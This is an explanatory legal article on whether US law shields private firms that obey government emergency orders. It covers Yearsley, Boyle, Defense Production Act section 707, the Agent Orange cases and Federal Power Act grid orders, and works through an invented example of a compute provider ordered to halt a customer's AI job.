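# Immunity for private firms that obey government emergency orders in US law

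## What can a firm be sued for when it obeys an emergency order?

In US law, an emergency order is a binding government instruction to a private party, issued under a statute that grants special powers in an emergency or for national defense. Federal officials use such orders to put military purchases ahead of civilian ones, to keep open a power plant that its owner meant to close, or to make a factory produce goods it has never made before. A firm that refuses usually risks punishment, but one that obeys may break its promises to customers, injure strangers or violate some other law, and the people it harms may sue it.

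Some federal emergency statutes protect firms that obey government orders. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 protects firms that comply with orders under that Act, which mostly concern production and supply for national defense. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act covers electricity companies during a grid emergency, and the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (the PREP Act) covers makers and users of medical products in a health emergency. A newer question is whether any of these statutes would protect a compute provider, meaning a firm that rents out the computing hardware on which others train or run AI systems. If the government ordered such a firm to halt a customer's work, the firm would want to know who could sue it and what defenses it would have.

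In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to compel General Motors to make ventilators. *Defending the Producers* (Class and Greenspoon 2020), an article for lawyers who defend companies, describes two sorts of claim that compelled production can bring. A manufacturer that delays a commercial customer's shipment to serve the government first may be sued for breach of contract. If it makes an unfamiliar product badly, it may face a claim in tort, which allows people to recover for wrongful injury even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. A regulator may also seek a penalty because the firm broke a rule, even though the regulator has suffered no loss.

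### An invented example

Suppose a federal agency orders a compute provider to stop one customer's job for 10 days. The job uses 20,000 chips, and the customer pays $3 per chip-hour. The order therefore removes 4.8 million chip-hours, worth $14.4 million in fees. These figures are invented and are used only to distinguish the claims.

The customer, an AI developer, can count its loss in several ways. The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which courts often follow but need not. Section 344, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, distinguishes three interests of a disappointed party. The restitution interest is the return of a benefit already given, here any part of the $14.4 million that the customer paid in advance. The reliance interest covers money spent because of the contract, such as the wages of engineers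 who sat idle. The expectation interest is the position the customer would have reached had the job run on time, and it includes lost profits. A developer that missed a product launch could claim lost profits well above $14.4 million, unless the contract caps or excludes them, as cloud contracts often do.

A hospital also loses service because it bought its scheduling software from a vendor whose programs share the cluster. The hospital has never dealt with the provider, so it would sue for negligence, arguing that the provider should have stopped the one job without shutting down the other programs. Courts in many states reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the hospital might lose for that reason alone. That rule would not block a claim by a patient whose treatment went wrong during the outage. A state health regulator might also seek a fine for the interruption.

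### Defense, immunity, preemption, compensation, indemnity

Lawyers use several easily confused terms for the ways a firm may avoid paying. The 1940 Supreme Court case *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* helps distinguish them. The federal government had hired a construction company to redirect part of the Missouri River. The company built the dikes its contract specified, and the river, as expected, washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The Yearsleys sued the company and lost.

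The company won on a defense, which is a reason, raised and proved in a lawsuit, not to hold the defendant liable. The company showed that it had done what the government instructed and that the government had lawfully authorized the work. An immunity is a rule that protects a person from liability for certain conduct, and it can apply even if the conduct was unlawful. Some immunities also spare the person a trial.

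Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Yearsleys sued the company under state law and lost, and the Supreme Court later cited their loss as a sign that federal interests govern the liability of firms that carry out federal contracts.

Compensation is money for whoever bore the loss. The Yearsleys could still seek it after losing to the contractor, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it appropriates (a "taking"), and the Court pointed them to a suit against the United States. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the firm for liability or costs. A firm may have immunity without an indemnity, or an indemnity without immunity. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military bought during the Vietnam War, settled with veterans who claimed injury, and one maker, Hercules, then asked the government to reimburse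 it. As Class and Greenspoon recount, the Supreme Court refused in 1996 to infer a promise of indemnity from the purchase contracts or from the government's use of compulsion.

### What contract law already excuses

Ordinary law deals better with the customer's claim than with the others in the example. Under the general rule in section 261 of the Restatement, a party to a contract can escape liability if an event that both sides had assumed would not happen makes its performance impracticable, through no fault of its own. Section 264, which Reed Smith's *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020) quotes, applies this rule to government action. If having to comply with a domestic or foreign regulation or order makes performance impracticable, the regulation or order counts as such an event. The provider would not have to prove separately that both sides had assumed there would be no halt.

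The provider would still have to prove the other elements of the excuse. According to an account on JD Supra, the excuse fails if the party took on the risk of such an order in the contract. The account also cites a 1984 decision in which a federal court excused McDonnell Douglas from supplying military aircraft parts to Iran after the overthrow of the Shah, a deal in which the United States government had intervened. The customer has a good argument against the excuse if the agency stopped the job because the provider had ignored its own security duties. The wording of the order also matters. An order to stop the job leaves the provider no lawful way to perform, but if the order is to free 20,000 specific chips, the provider might still be able to run the job on others.

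The rule is firmer for sales of goods. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that states enact individually, excuses a seller for delay or non-delivery caused by an unforeseen contingency or by good-faith compliance with a government regulation or order. The order qualifies "whether or not it later proves to be invalid", in the words of the Maine Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*. A seller acts in good faith if it honestly believes it is acting lawfully under the order, and it need not predict how a court will rule on the agency's powers. The text of section 264 has no similar wording about invalid orders, but the drafters' commentary on it also does not require the order to be valid.

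In return, the seller must warn its buyers and, if it has lost only part of its capacity, divide the rest fairly among its customers. The text mentions only sellers, but vLex's *Impracticability (Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions)* reports that most courts let buyers use the excuse too. That could matter to a customer with a minimum monthly commitment.

Section 2-615 may not protect a compute provider, because it covers a "contract for sale" of goods, and a customer who rents time on someone else's machines over a network buys no goods. The New York State Senate's *Excused Performance* is that state's version of a parallel rule for leases of goods, which also covers orders that turn out to be invalid. A firm that leases racks of servers for two years and delivers them to the customer's building could probably rely on that rule. But a lease transfers the right to possess and use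 the goods, and the provider in the example keeps its chips in its own data center. A court might apply the UCC rule by analogy. It would more likely treat the contract as one for services and apply the common law, under which the provider could rely on section 264 and the decisions of its state's courts.

Those decisions are harsher than the Restatement suggests. Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, found that courts almost never excuse a party unless the contract itself provides for it. The leading New York case is *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), in which a roller-skating rink could not buy the liability insurance its lease required because of a crisis in the insurance market. The court held that impossibility excuses a party only when an event that the parties could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract destroys the subject matter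 or the means of performance. Johnston counted 195 later New York cases that cite or discuss *Kel Kim*, and only one granted an excuse. New York matters because businesses often choose its law. Johnston cites a study of almost 3,000 corporate contracts in which about half of the non-merger contracts that specified a state's law chose New York's.

His evidence is less discouraging for our provider than it looks, because in the one case where the excuse succeeded, performance would have violated a court order. Johnston makes the same exception for the whole period since 1900, writing that courts refused to excuse performance "barring government orders prohibiting contract performance". In most of the famous cases where the excuse failed, the order made a bargain worse but didn't forbid anyone to keep it. When the government banned the sale of new cars in the Second World War, a Los Angeles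 dealer tried to escape the lease on his showroom, and the California court held him to it because he could still use or sublet the premises. Shops and restaurants that closed under COVID-19 orders still owed rent, since no governor had prohibited them from paying it. An order to halt a computing job forbids what the provider promised to do, so the provider has a stronger case for being excused.

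This defense is weakest on foreseeability. Under *Kel Kim*, an event does not excuse performance if the parties could have foreseen it and provided for it, so a provider that signs a contract after the government has begun to talk about halting AI work will struggle to argue that a halt was unforeseeable. Reed Smith reads section 264 similarly, as a rule for parties who had little or no reason to expect a change in the law.

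The standard precaution is a force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse a party from performing. Rothstein (2022) notes that these clauses usually list acts of government and that courts construe them narrowly. Under the two-step inquiry Johnston describes, the event must be on the list, and the clause must excuse the particular obligation in dispute. Firms have lost at each step. The clothing retailer Gap had a New York lease that defined force majeure to include government controls in a public emergency, but the lease reduced the rent only after fire or similar damage, so Gap owed rent for the months of the COVID-19 restrictions. A clause that lists an event without excusing the obligation can also leave a firm worse off than having no clause. The court took the lease's mention of emergency controls as proof that the parties had foreseen them, and so denied Gap the common-law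 excuse as well.

Section 269 of the Restatement, the subject of Seyfarth's *Reemergence of the Doctrine of Temporary Impracticality or Frustration Under Section 269* (2020), covers temporary obstacles and ordinarily suspends the duty to perform. An excuse based on a ten-day order would therefore last about ten days, and the provider would have to restart the job when the order ended. The excuse defeats the claim for lost profits, but the provider cannot charge for computing it did not supply and will normally have to refund a customer who paid in advance. The provider loses the $14.4 million either way. The excuse does not affect the hospital, which made no contract.

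### Doing the government's work

The provider would rely on *Yearsley* against the hospital. That decision protects a firm only if the government validly conferred the authority and the firm stayed within it. The first condition creates an odd contrast with the UCC, which excuses a seller of goods from liability to its customer when it obeys an invalid order in good faith. A contractor that does the same loses its *Yearsley* protection against an injured third party.

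The doctrine may not apply at all. The provider has no contract with the agency and supplies it with nothing. *Yearsley* drew on agency law, the rules about people who act on another's behalf, and a firm ordered to stop working for someone else is not obviously acting on the government's behalf. Class and Greenspoon argue that manufacturers under compulsion should have the protection on certain conditions. Their argument would need a further step to cover a firm that makes nothing and only switches something off.

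In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on February 25, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected many contractors' view that *Yearsley* gives them "derivative sovereign immunity", a share in the government's own freedom from suit. GEO runs a detention facility in Aurora, Colorado, for the federal immigration service. Former detainees sued over a work program that paid $1 a day and a policy that made them clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours of solitary confinement. GEO answered that the government had authorized and directed both. The trial judge found that the contract did not instruct GEO to adopt the policies and ruled that the case should go to trial, but GEO tried to appeal immediately.

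Whether GEO could appeal before the final judgment depended on whether *Yearsley* provides a defense to liability or an immunity from suit. A party in federal court must normally wait for the final judgment to appeal, except for a narrow set of rulings that a later appeal would be too late to correct. A wrongful denial of immunity from suit can be one of these rulings because the trial itself is the harm. Justice Kagan reasoned in the opinion, which is available in full on FindLaw, that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only when, and only because, it acted lawfully. Whether a contractor obeyed the law is a question about the merits, which an appeals court can review after the final judgment, so GEO had to wait.

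All nine Justices agreed on the result, but Justice Alito thought the reasoning too simple. He noted that qualified immunity, which protects government officials, often depends on whether the official broke the law, yet it still counts as an immunity from suit. He would have asked whether an immediate appeal serves a very important public interest, and he found none for contractors. Both views have the same practical effect for a provider. It can still ask the trial judge to end the case early under *Yearsley*, but if the judge refuses, it must either settle or go through the trial and appeal afterward.

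The other contractor doctrine comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer under state law because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required that design. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the resulting test in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Federal law displaces such a claim if the United States approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers involved. The rationale is that the government may not be sued for its choice of design, and a suit against the manufacturer would challenge that choice indirectly.

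*Hencely* shows how narrow the *Boyle* defense is. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb on the base and killed five people. The Army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract and the base's rules required. A soldier disabled by the blast sued Fluor for negligence, but a federal appeals court held that such claims are barred when they arise from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in April 2026. The majority held that preemption must rest on the Constitution or a valid statute, and that *Boyle* helps a contractor only where the government directed the very thing that the plaintiff complains of. The three dissenters would have barred the suit because war belongs exclusively to the federal government, but that reasoning would do little for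 a domestic firm such as a data center in Ohio.

The majority repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. A state may still require the maker to add a safety feature, because the maker can comply with both the contract and state law. An agency that writes "stop this job by midnight" has likewise specified only a result. If the provider cuts power to the whole cluster because that is quicker, the hospital is complaining about a method the agency never chose, and *Boyle* offers no protection. The provider would have a much stronger defense if the order required it to cut power to the cluster, particularly if it had told the agency beforehand that a hospital was on the same machines. Even then, *Boyle* is a rule about military equipment, and the provider would be asking a court to extend it shortly after the Supreme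 Court declined to.

Congress can go further than the courts in protecting contractors from suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) lists a statutory bar on suits against contractors among the possible responses to *Hencely*, and notes that one already exists for atomic weapons testing.

Contract excuses don't protect the provider from the fine, because the regulator is not enforcing a contract. The provider's best argument against the state health regulator is ordinary preemption, under which a state command gives way when a firm cannot obey both it and a federal command. This argument requires a valid federal command. It also requires a real conflict, so it covers stopping the customer's job but may well not cover taking down the hospital's software. Preemption displaces only state law, so it is no defense against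 a federal regulator. If a federal rule on health data required the provider to keep certain records available during the same ten days, the provider would have to hope that the two agencies resolved the conflict, or find a statute that bars penalties as well as damages.

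## Which claims does section 707 of the Defense Production Act bar?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Section 101, the provision that most often puts suppliers in conflict with their customers, lets the President require a firm to accept contracts that promote the national defense and to perform them before all its other contracts. Officials use this power by giving an order a priority rating. Class and Greenspoon cite a government report that the Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year.

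Suppose a shop makes 100 valves a month and has promised all of March's output to a refinery. The Navy then sends a rated order for 80 valves. The shop must fill that order first, so the refinery receives 20 valves in March and has a claim for breach of contract. The shop could not safely have kept its promise to the refinery, because a firm that disobeys a rated order faces criminal penalties and possibly an injunction (Fuson, Damron and Crawford, *Litigation Risks Related to the Defense Production Act*, 2020).

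Section 101 also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities by directing how firms use them. An allocation can displace the refinery's order even if the government buys nothing from the shop. If officials reserved all of a certain alloy for aircraft, the shop could no longer make the refinery's valves. According to Class and Greenspoon, as of 2020 the government had not used this power since the end of the Cold War, except to keep certain civilian airliners available for military transport.

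In 1952, two years after the Act, a Senate committee gave the clearest account of why Congress protected suppliers. It wrote that Congress had included section 707 to encourage and assist people to comply. The committee knew that common-law excuses such as impossibility would already cover many of the same cases. But section 707 protects the firm even if it could have foreseen the order. The Justice Department quoted the committee's account in its Supreme Court brief in *Hercules v. United States*, the case about reimbursing the makers of Agent Orange.

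### The immunity sentence

The first sentence of section 707, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4557, protects any person from liability "for damages or penalties for any act or failure to act" that results "directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the Act. This protection applies even if a court later declares the order invalid.

In section 707, "no person" includes people who never received an order. The 1950 text referred to "his compliance", which suggested that a firm could rely only on its own obedience. Congress deleted "his" in 1952, and the Senate committee explained the change with the example of a contractor who cannot perform because the government has forbidden his suppliers to make or ship the parts he needs. Similarly, if a refinery fails to deliver fuel to an airline because its valve supplier obeyed a Navy order and left it without valves, the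 refinery can rely on the supplier's compliance.

"Damages" are compensation for a loss, and "penalties" would ordinarily include a regulator's fine. It is less clear whether either word covers a refund. If the refinery paid for its valves in advance, it can argue that it wants its own money back, not compensation. The sentence also doesn't mention injunctions, although a judge could hardly order the shop to serve the refinery first while a valid federal order required the opposite. It doesn't mention freedom from trial either, so under *GEO Group v. Menocal* a firm probably could not appeal immediately if the trial judge rejected its section 707 argument.

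"Act or failure to act" covers both the shipment to the Navy and the missing shipment to the refinery. The words "directly or indirectly" include acts and failures that result from compliance through intermediate steps. If the shop had to choose which of five civilian customers to postpone, the postponed customer could not easily defeat the protection by pointing to that choice.

The main limit on immunity under section 707 is the "compliance" requirement. The firm has to connect the conduct that caused the harm to something the order required. For example, if a Navy order required only 80 valves, a shop that closes for a month to refit its factory cannot blame the order for the whole delay.

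Agencies that run priority programs have repeated the protection in their own rules. The Commerce Department's version, which Class and Greenspoon quote, is 15 CFR 700.90, and the Energy Department's is 10 CFR 217.90. Both protect compliance with the agency's rules or with "an official action", and otherwise closely follow the statute. Neither specifically mentions breach of contract or injuries, so they do not settle the main dispute about section 707.

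### Agent Orange

The dispute is whether section 707 bars only claims by customers whose orders the firm had to delay or cancel, or also claims by people hurt by the product the government made the firm produce. The text mentions neither group. The leading decisions come from the Agent Orange litigation.

The Wm. T. Thompson Company had declined to bid to make Agent Orange, but the government used the Act to make it supply the herbicide under two contracts, dated 1967 and 1968. When veterans sued, the manufacturers argued that section 707 barred the claims. Chief Judge Jack Weinstein of the Eastern District of New York rejected that argument in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984), while approving a $180 million settlement.

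Weinstein reasoned that the protection should match the risks that compulsion creates. For example, a contractor may have to break its contracts with others, or hurried production may endanger employees or users. He saw no logical connection between compulsion and the danger of the herbicide itself. He wrote that every government contractor runs the risk that its product will hurt someone, and that the government contractor defense already accounts for this risk. He also thought Congress was unlikely to make such a major change in tort law without saying so explicitly.

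Weinstein's second example is a tort claim, although lawyers often cite the decision as limiting section 707 to contract claims. A worker who loses a hand because the factory doubled its pace to meet a rated order would sue for negligence, and on Weinstein's reasoning section 707 could protect the employer.

Thompson's share of the settlement was $3,096,597. The company then sued the United States, arguing among other things that section 707 implied a promise to reimburse it. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most contract claims against the federal government, ruled against Thompson by two votes to one in *Hercules Incorporated v. United States* (1994). The majority read section 707 as a defense against claims by non-government customers whose contracts a firm has to break to serve the government.

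The majority relied mainly on section 101, which lets the President compel a firm to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority" and does not mention later use of the goods. The risk section 101 imposes is therefore that the firm will have to break other contracts, and the majority held that section 707 protects only against liability for breaking them. It compared this protection to the common-law excuse of impossibility, as an earlier court had in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether Weinstein was right about hurried production.

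Judge Plager dissented. He wrote that if Congress had wanted to protect only against contract claims, it could have referred to liability for breach of contractual obligations, but it used much broader words. He also thought the majority had overlooked the Act's effect on businesses. In his view, the government has substantial control of a firm's operations when it can force the firm to accept a contract and perform it ahead of everything else.

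The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to adopt the narrower reading. As Class and Greenspoon recount, the Court decided *Hercules* in 1996 without ruling on which claims section 707 bars.

These rulings carry less weight on injury claims than their wording suggests. Weinstein was estimating the veterans' chances at trial to judge whether a settlement was fair. The Federal Circuit was deciding whether the government owed Thompson money, and it could have refused reimbursement even if section 707 barred every claim the veterans had. In its brief, the Justice Department cites a more direct ruling, *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp.* (1995), in which another appeals court rejected Hercules' argument that section 707 protected it from liability under federal environmental law. The department also claimed that every court to consider the matter had rejected a reading as broad as Thompson's.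 But its list includes *Eastern Air Lines*, a case with no injury claim, in which section 707 helped a manufacturer that an airline had sued over late aircraft.

In 2020, when carmakers were starting to build ventilators, lawyers still considered it an open question whether section 707 bars tort claims. Fuson and colleagues were confident that the Act protects a firm from claims by customers whose orders were displaced, but called its protection against tort claims uncertain at best and "likely limited". Class and Greenspoon argued that the section covers tort claims too. Weinstein had assumed that a government order adds little to the danger of a product, and they answered that it adds a good deal when a firm has to make something it has never made before.

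### Which reading fits the text?

The history of the sentence supports Plager's reading more than his dissent suggests. Its predecessor in the Second War Powers Act of 1942 protected firms against damages or penalties "for any default under any contract or order". In 1950 Congress kept "damages or penalties" and chose to replace the language limited to contracts with "any act or failure to act". But the committee reports don't explain the change, and the drafters may have thought they were only simplifying the wording.

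The 1942 law used the word "penalties" for contract defaults, where it could refer to sums that a contract fixes in advance for late delivery. This also weakens one argument for the broader reading, which is that "penalties" in section 707 must mean fines because nobody pays a fine for breaching a contract. A firm facing a regulator therefore cannot rely on that word alone.

A better argument against the Federal Circuit's reasoning is that section 707 protects compliance with orders under the whole Act. The original Act had seven sets of powers. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, these included powers to requisition property, set price and wage ceilings, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953. An employer that obeyed a wage ceiling might have faced a claim from workers it had promised a raise, who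 were not customers displaced by a priority order. The second sentence of section 707 refers specifically to title I, which contains section 101, but the first has no such restriction, so it is hard to see why the protection should extend only as far as the risks of section 101.

The broader reading also has a serious problem. The Justice Department warned that this reading could excuse a contractor for breaking any law, including environmental rules, while carrying out a compelled contract. Congress would probably have debated such a broad protection, but there is no sign that it did.

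Courts could limit the immunity by reading the word "compliance" narrowly, regardless of who is suing. According to the Justice Department, the government's orders for Agent Orange specified the herbicides and their proportions but did not mention dioxin, the contaminant that the veterans blamed for their illnesses. Its presence depended on how a manufacturer made one of the ingredients, and each manufacturer used its own method. Hercules changed its method and removed the dioxin from its product. A court could have held that any injury from dioxin resulted from a manufacturer's choice of process and not from compliance with the order. A firm would then be protected if the order required the feature that caused the injury, but would remain liable for its own mistakes. The result would resemble the *Boyle* defense, but it would rest on a statute, which is what the majority in *Hencely* asked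 for.

This reading fits the statute's words better, but a firm cannot count on courts to adopt it. The Federal Circuit's decision is the most detailed appellate analysis of the question, and a judge faced with an injured plaintiff has reason to follow it.

The Agent Orange litigation did not involve a third party harmed because a firm stopped serving one of its customers. Suppose the shop's valves were for oxygen equipment, and a patient died because a hospital's order came second to the Navy's. The Federal Circuit's description of the defense does not cover the family's claim, because the patient was not the shop's customer. But the court's reasoning supports the shop, because the death would result from the priority itself, which is the risk that section 101 imposes. The Senate committee's 1952 report also helps the shop, since it described the protection as covering liability "under contract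 or otherwise". Even the Justice Department accepted that a displaced customer might sue for something other than breach of contract, such as interference with its business. On balance, the shop has a better argument against the patient's family than Thompson had against the veterans, but a court would have to go further than the Federal Circuit did to accept it.

### Equal terms for priority orders

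The second sentence of section 707 forbids anyone to discriminate against rated orders, or against orders for which the government has allocated materials or facilities. A supplier may not charge higher prices or impose different terms for them than for "other generally comparable orders or contracts". If the refinery pays $500 a valve, the shop cannot charge the Navy $700 for the same valve in the same quantity, even if the Navy's order disrupted its schedule.

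The Federal Circuit thought this sentence supported its reading because it too is about priority, but it can support the opposite conclusion. Part of the reasoning in *Boyle* was that a contractor facing liability for the government's design will either refuse the work or raise its price. A firm under a rated order generally cannot refuse, and the ban on discrimination may stop it from charging more for the risk of lawsuits or demanding an indemnity that its other customers do not give. Immunity would make up for this lost bargaining power. The argument is weaker for a firm that has never made the product. A carmaker building its first ventilators has no comparable orders of its own, so the ban leaves it more room to negotiate a price that reflects the risk.

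### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 707 does not protect firms from antitrust claims. In some emergencies the government may ask competitors to cooperate instead of sending each of them an order. Manufacturers that share out scarce parts or divide up production at the government's request risk violating the antitrust laws. Section 708 provides that nothing in the Act creates an immunity or defense under those laws except the defense in section 708 itself.

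To qualify, the firms need an agreement that the government has initiated and approved. The President, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may directly threaten the national defense or its preparedness programs. The official in charge then normally develops the agreement with the firms at meetings that include the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, or their delegates. The rules require seven days' public notice of each meeting and a verbatim transcript. The agreement takes effect only after the official certifies in writing that it is necessary and the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. It expires after five years unless both renew their findings.

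To use the section's defense in a civil or criminal antitrust case, a firm must prove that it followed the section, its regulations and the terms of the agreement. For anything beyond the drafting stage, it must also prove that it acted within the scope of the approved agreement, and the government must have actively supervised that agreement. Before 1991, the firm also had to show good faith. Congress replaced that requirement with a rule that the defense fails if the other side shows that the firm acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

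The same 1991 amendments added a defense to breach-of-contract claims. It applies if the breach was "caused predominantly" by action taken during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. This test is stricter than section 707's "directly or indirectly". If a manufacturer misses a delivery partly because it sent parts to a competitor under the agreement and partly because its own machine broke down, it has to show that the agreement was the main cause. It must still meet any duty to limit the customer's loss, for example by helping to find another supplier.

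Section 708 contains no defense for personal injuries. A participant in a voluntary agreement could try to rely on section 707, but it would have to show that it was complying with a rule, regulation or order, and an agreement it was free to refuse does not qualify. A firm that volunteers may therefore have less protection than one that waits for an order. The contract defense in section 708 is also relevant to the Agent Orange dispute, because Congress referred expressly to breach of contract when it wanted to limit a defense to such claims. However, that provision dates from 1991 and is only weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1950.

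### When the powers expire

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 through August 1991 and from October through November 2025. Congress ended the second lapse by extending the powers to January 30, 2026. In December 2025 it extended them again, to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The expiry date was the same in August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* described a bill, H.R. 7688, that would add five years.

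The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists sections 707 and 708 among the few provisions exempt from the Act's expiry clause (50 U.S.C. § 4564). If the valve shop filled a rated order in 2024 and the refinery sues while the Act's other powers are lapsed, the shop still has its defense.

The exemption does not let officials issue new orders. In *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that during the 2025 lapse, agencies could not award new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones until Congress renewed the Act. Work under existing rated contracts could continue, and agencies could arguably place new rated orders under a rated contract that already allowed repeat orders. A firm that receives an order dated after September 30, 2026 therefore needs to check whether Congress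 had extended the power by that date, or whether the order belongs to an older rated contract.

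## What does the Federal Power Act protect when the government issues a grid emergency order?

In 2015 Congress added a protection for emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which governs the interstate electricity trade. The protection covers only environmental law. This leaves less room for dispute than section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which courts have argued about for decades because its immunity sentence names no field of law.

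### What the Energy Department can order

Section 202(c) lets the Department of Energy issue orders during a war, or whenever it determines that an emergency exists. The emergency may come from a sudden rise in demand, from a shortage of electricity, generating plants, power lines, fuel or water, or from "other causes". The department may then require whatever temporary connections, generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity it judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. It need not give notice or hold a hearing first.

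Most orders go to utilities or to grid operators, the organizations that match supply with demand across a region and tell power plants when to run. A typical order names some plants and lets the operator tell them to run even if doing so would violate their pollution permits. Officials used the power heavily during the Second World War and rarely in the decades that followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025) cites a compilation showing 22 uses during the war, seven from 1945 to 1977, and none between 1977 and 2000.

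### Ordered to run, then fined for running

Before 2015, a plant owner who obeyed an emergency order could still face penalties for the resulting emissions. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act of 2012* (2012), a report on an early version of the amendment, describes two cases involving the power company Mirant.

In August 2005 Mirant shut its Potomac River plant in Virginia in response to orders from state regulators, who were concerned that modeling showed local air pollution above federal limits. The plant supplied central Washington, including the White House and the Capitol, so the District of Columbia's utility commission asked the Department of Energy to intervene. In December the department ordered Mirant to restart the plant. The next year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Mirant agreed on operating terms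 that took the emergency order into account. On February 23, 2007, while still running under an emergency order, the plant exceeded a three-hour pollution limit. Virginia issued a notice of violation a month later and then fined Mirant. State regulators had warned in 2005 that the Federal Power Act does not put grid reliability above federal or state environmental law.

The committee did not give the amount of the fine, and there is some doubt about whether anyone paid it. A Congressional Budget Office cost estimate in the same report cites the department's statement that none of its six emergency orders since 1978 had "resulted in the payment of penalties". The department may have been counting only federal penalties, or Mirant may never have paid, but the committee did not reconcile the two accounts.

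The other case is weaker support for the amendment. Mirant's Potrero plant in San Francisco had a permit that limited it to 877 hours of operation a year. The department ordered California generators to supply power from December 2000 to February 2001, during the state's energy crisis. The grid operator then told Mirant that it would need Potrero beyond its limit for the rest of 2001. Mirant obtained approval from the EPA and the local air regulator, but the city and several environmental groups sued. The violations they alleged happened after the emergency order had expired, so an immunity for obeying such orders would not have covered them.

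Representatives Pete Olson, Mike Doyle and Gene Green introduced the bill in March 2012. One member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the wholesale power market, testified that all four sitting commissioners thought generators should not have to choose which law to break. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, and Congress enacted it three years later as part of a transportation act. By then it had gained a paragraph that keeps the protection in place even if a court later sets the order aside.

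### The 2015 protection

Under the text Congress enacted, an action or omission necessary to comply with a section 202(c) order does not count as a violation of any federal, state or local environmental law. It also may not subject the party to "any requirement, civil or criminal liability, or a citizen suit" under that law. Private people or local groups bring citizen suits to enforce environmental statutes, as San Francisco did against Mirant. Because the conduct is not a violation, a regulator that punishes repeat offenders more severely should leave it out of the firm's record.

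The words "necessary to comply" make this protection narrower than that of section 707, which covers anything resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance. If an order requires a plant to run a boiler, the owner is protected for the boiler's unavoidable emissions, but would have trouble claiming protection for extra emissions caused by leaving a working filter switched off.

The protection also covers steps taken "to voluntarily comply" with an order. The committee explained that these words cover a party that receives an order and obeys it even though it may have no legal duty to. It gave no example, but a likely one seems to be a utility owned by a state or city, whose duty to obey might be disputed. The Defense Production Act gives less protection to those who act voluntarily.

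Many orders permit a firm to exceed its limits, often at the firm's own request, but do not require it to. A plaintiff could argue that exceeding the limits is not "necessary to comply" with such an order, an issue the committee did not discuss. The firm's best answer is that Congress expressly covered voluntary compliance, though this relies on a broad reading of the committee's explanation.

In exchange for the protection, Congress put limits on any order that may conflict with an environmental rule. Such an order cannot require a plant to run outside the hours necessary to meet the emergency and serve the public interest. It must be consistent with environmental law as far as practicable and minimize environmental harm, which the committee took to include harm to public health. It expires within 90 days. To renew it, the department must consult the federal agency responsible for the affected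 environmental interest and adopt the conditions that agency thinks necessary. The department may reject a condition that would prevent the order from addressing the emergency, but it must publicly explain why.

These duties fall on the department, not the firm, and they allow it to renew an order any number of times. The committee wrote that it did not intend "long-term or indefinite noncompliance". But in the longest case since 2000, successive orders let two coal-fired units at Yorktown, Virginia, exceed mercury limits as needed from June 2017 to March 2019, while a utility built a transmission facility.

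### What the protection leaves out

The protection removes liability only under "such environmental law or regulation", so it does not cover contract claims. Suppose a utility plans to close a plant on May 31 and has hired a demolition company to start work the next day. An emergency order then keeps the plant open for 90 days. If the demolition company sues over its idle crews, section 202(c) gives the utility no defense, and the utility must rely on the contract's force majeure clause or on the common-law excuse for government orders.

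Ordinary tort claims survive too. If an old boiler explodes during those 90 days and burns a worker, the claim arises under state negligence law or workers' compensation, neither of which is environmental law. A federal workplace-safety fine would also remain valid, since the committee wrote that "environmental law" should not include the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Atomic Energy Act.

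It is less clear whether the Act protects a plant's owner from a neighbor who blames the plant's smoke for an asthma attack. She might sue for nuisance, the common-law claim for unreasonable interference with the use of land, which people brought against polluters long before environmental statutes existed. The owner could argue that nuisance law is environmental law when the complaint is about pollution. The Congressional Budget Office gave that argument some support by loosely describing the bill as displacing state and local "environmental and liability laws". But the committee wrote throughout about permits, pollution limits and regulators, and a court would probably take environmental law to mean statutes and rules of that kind. The Act would still help the owner against a negligence claim, because plaintiffs often use a regulatory violation as evidence of negligence, and the Act treats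 the owner as not having committed one.

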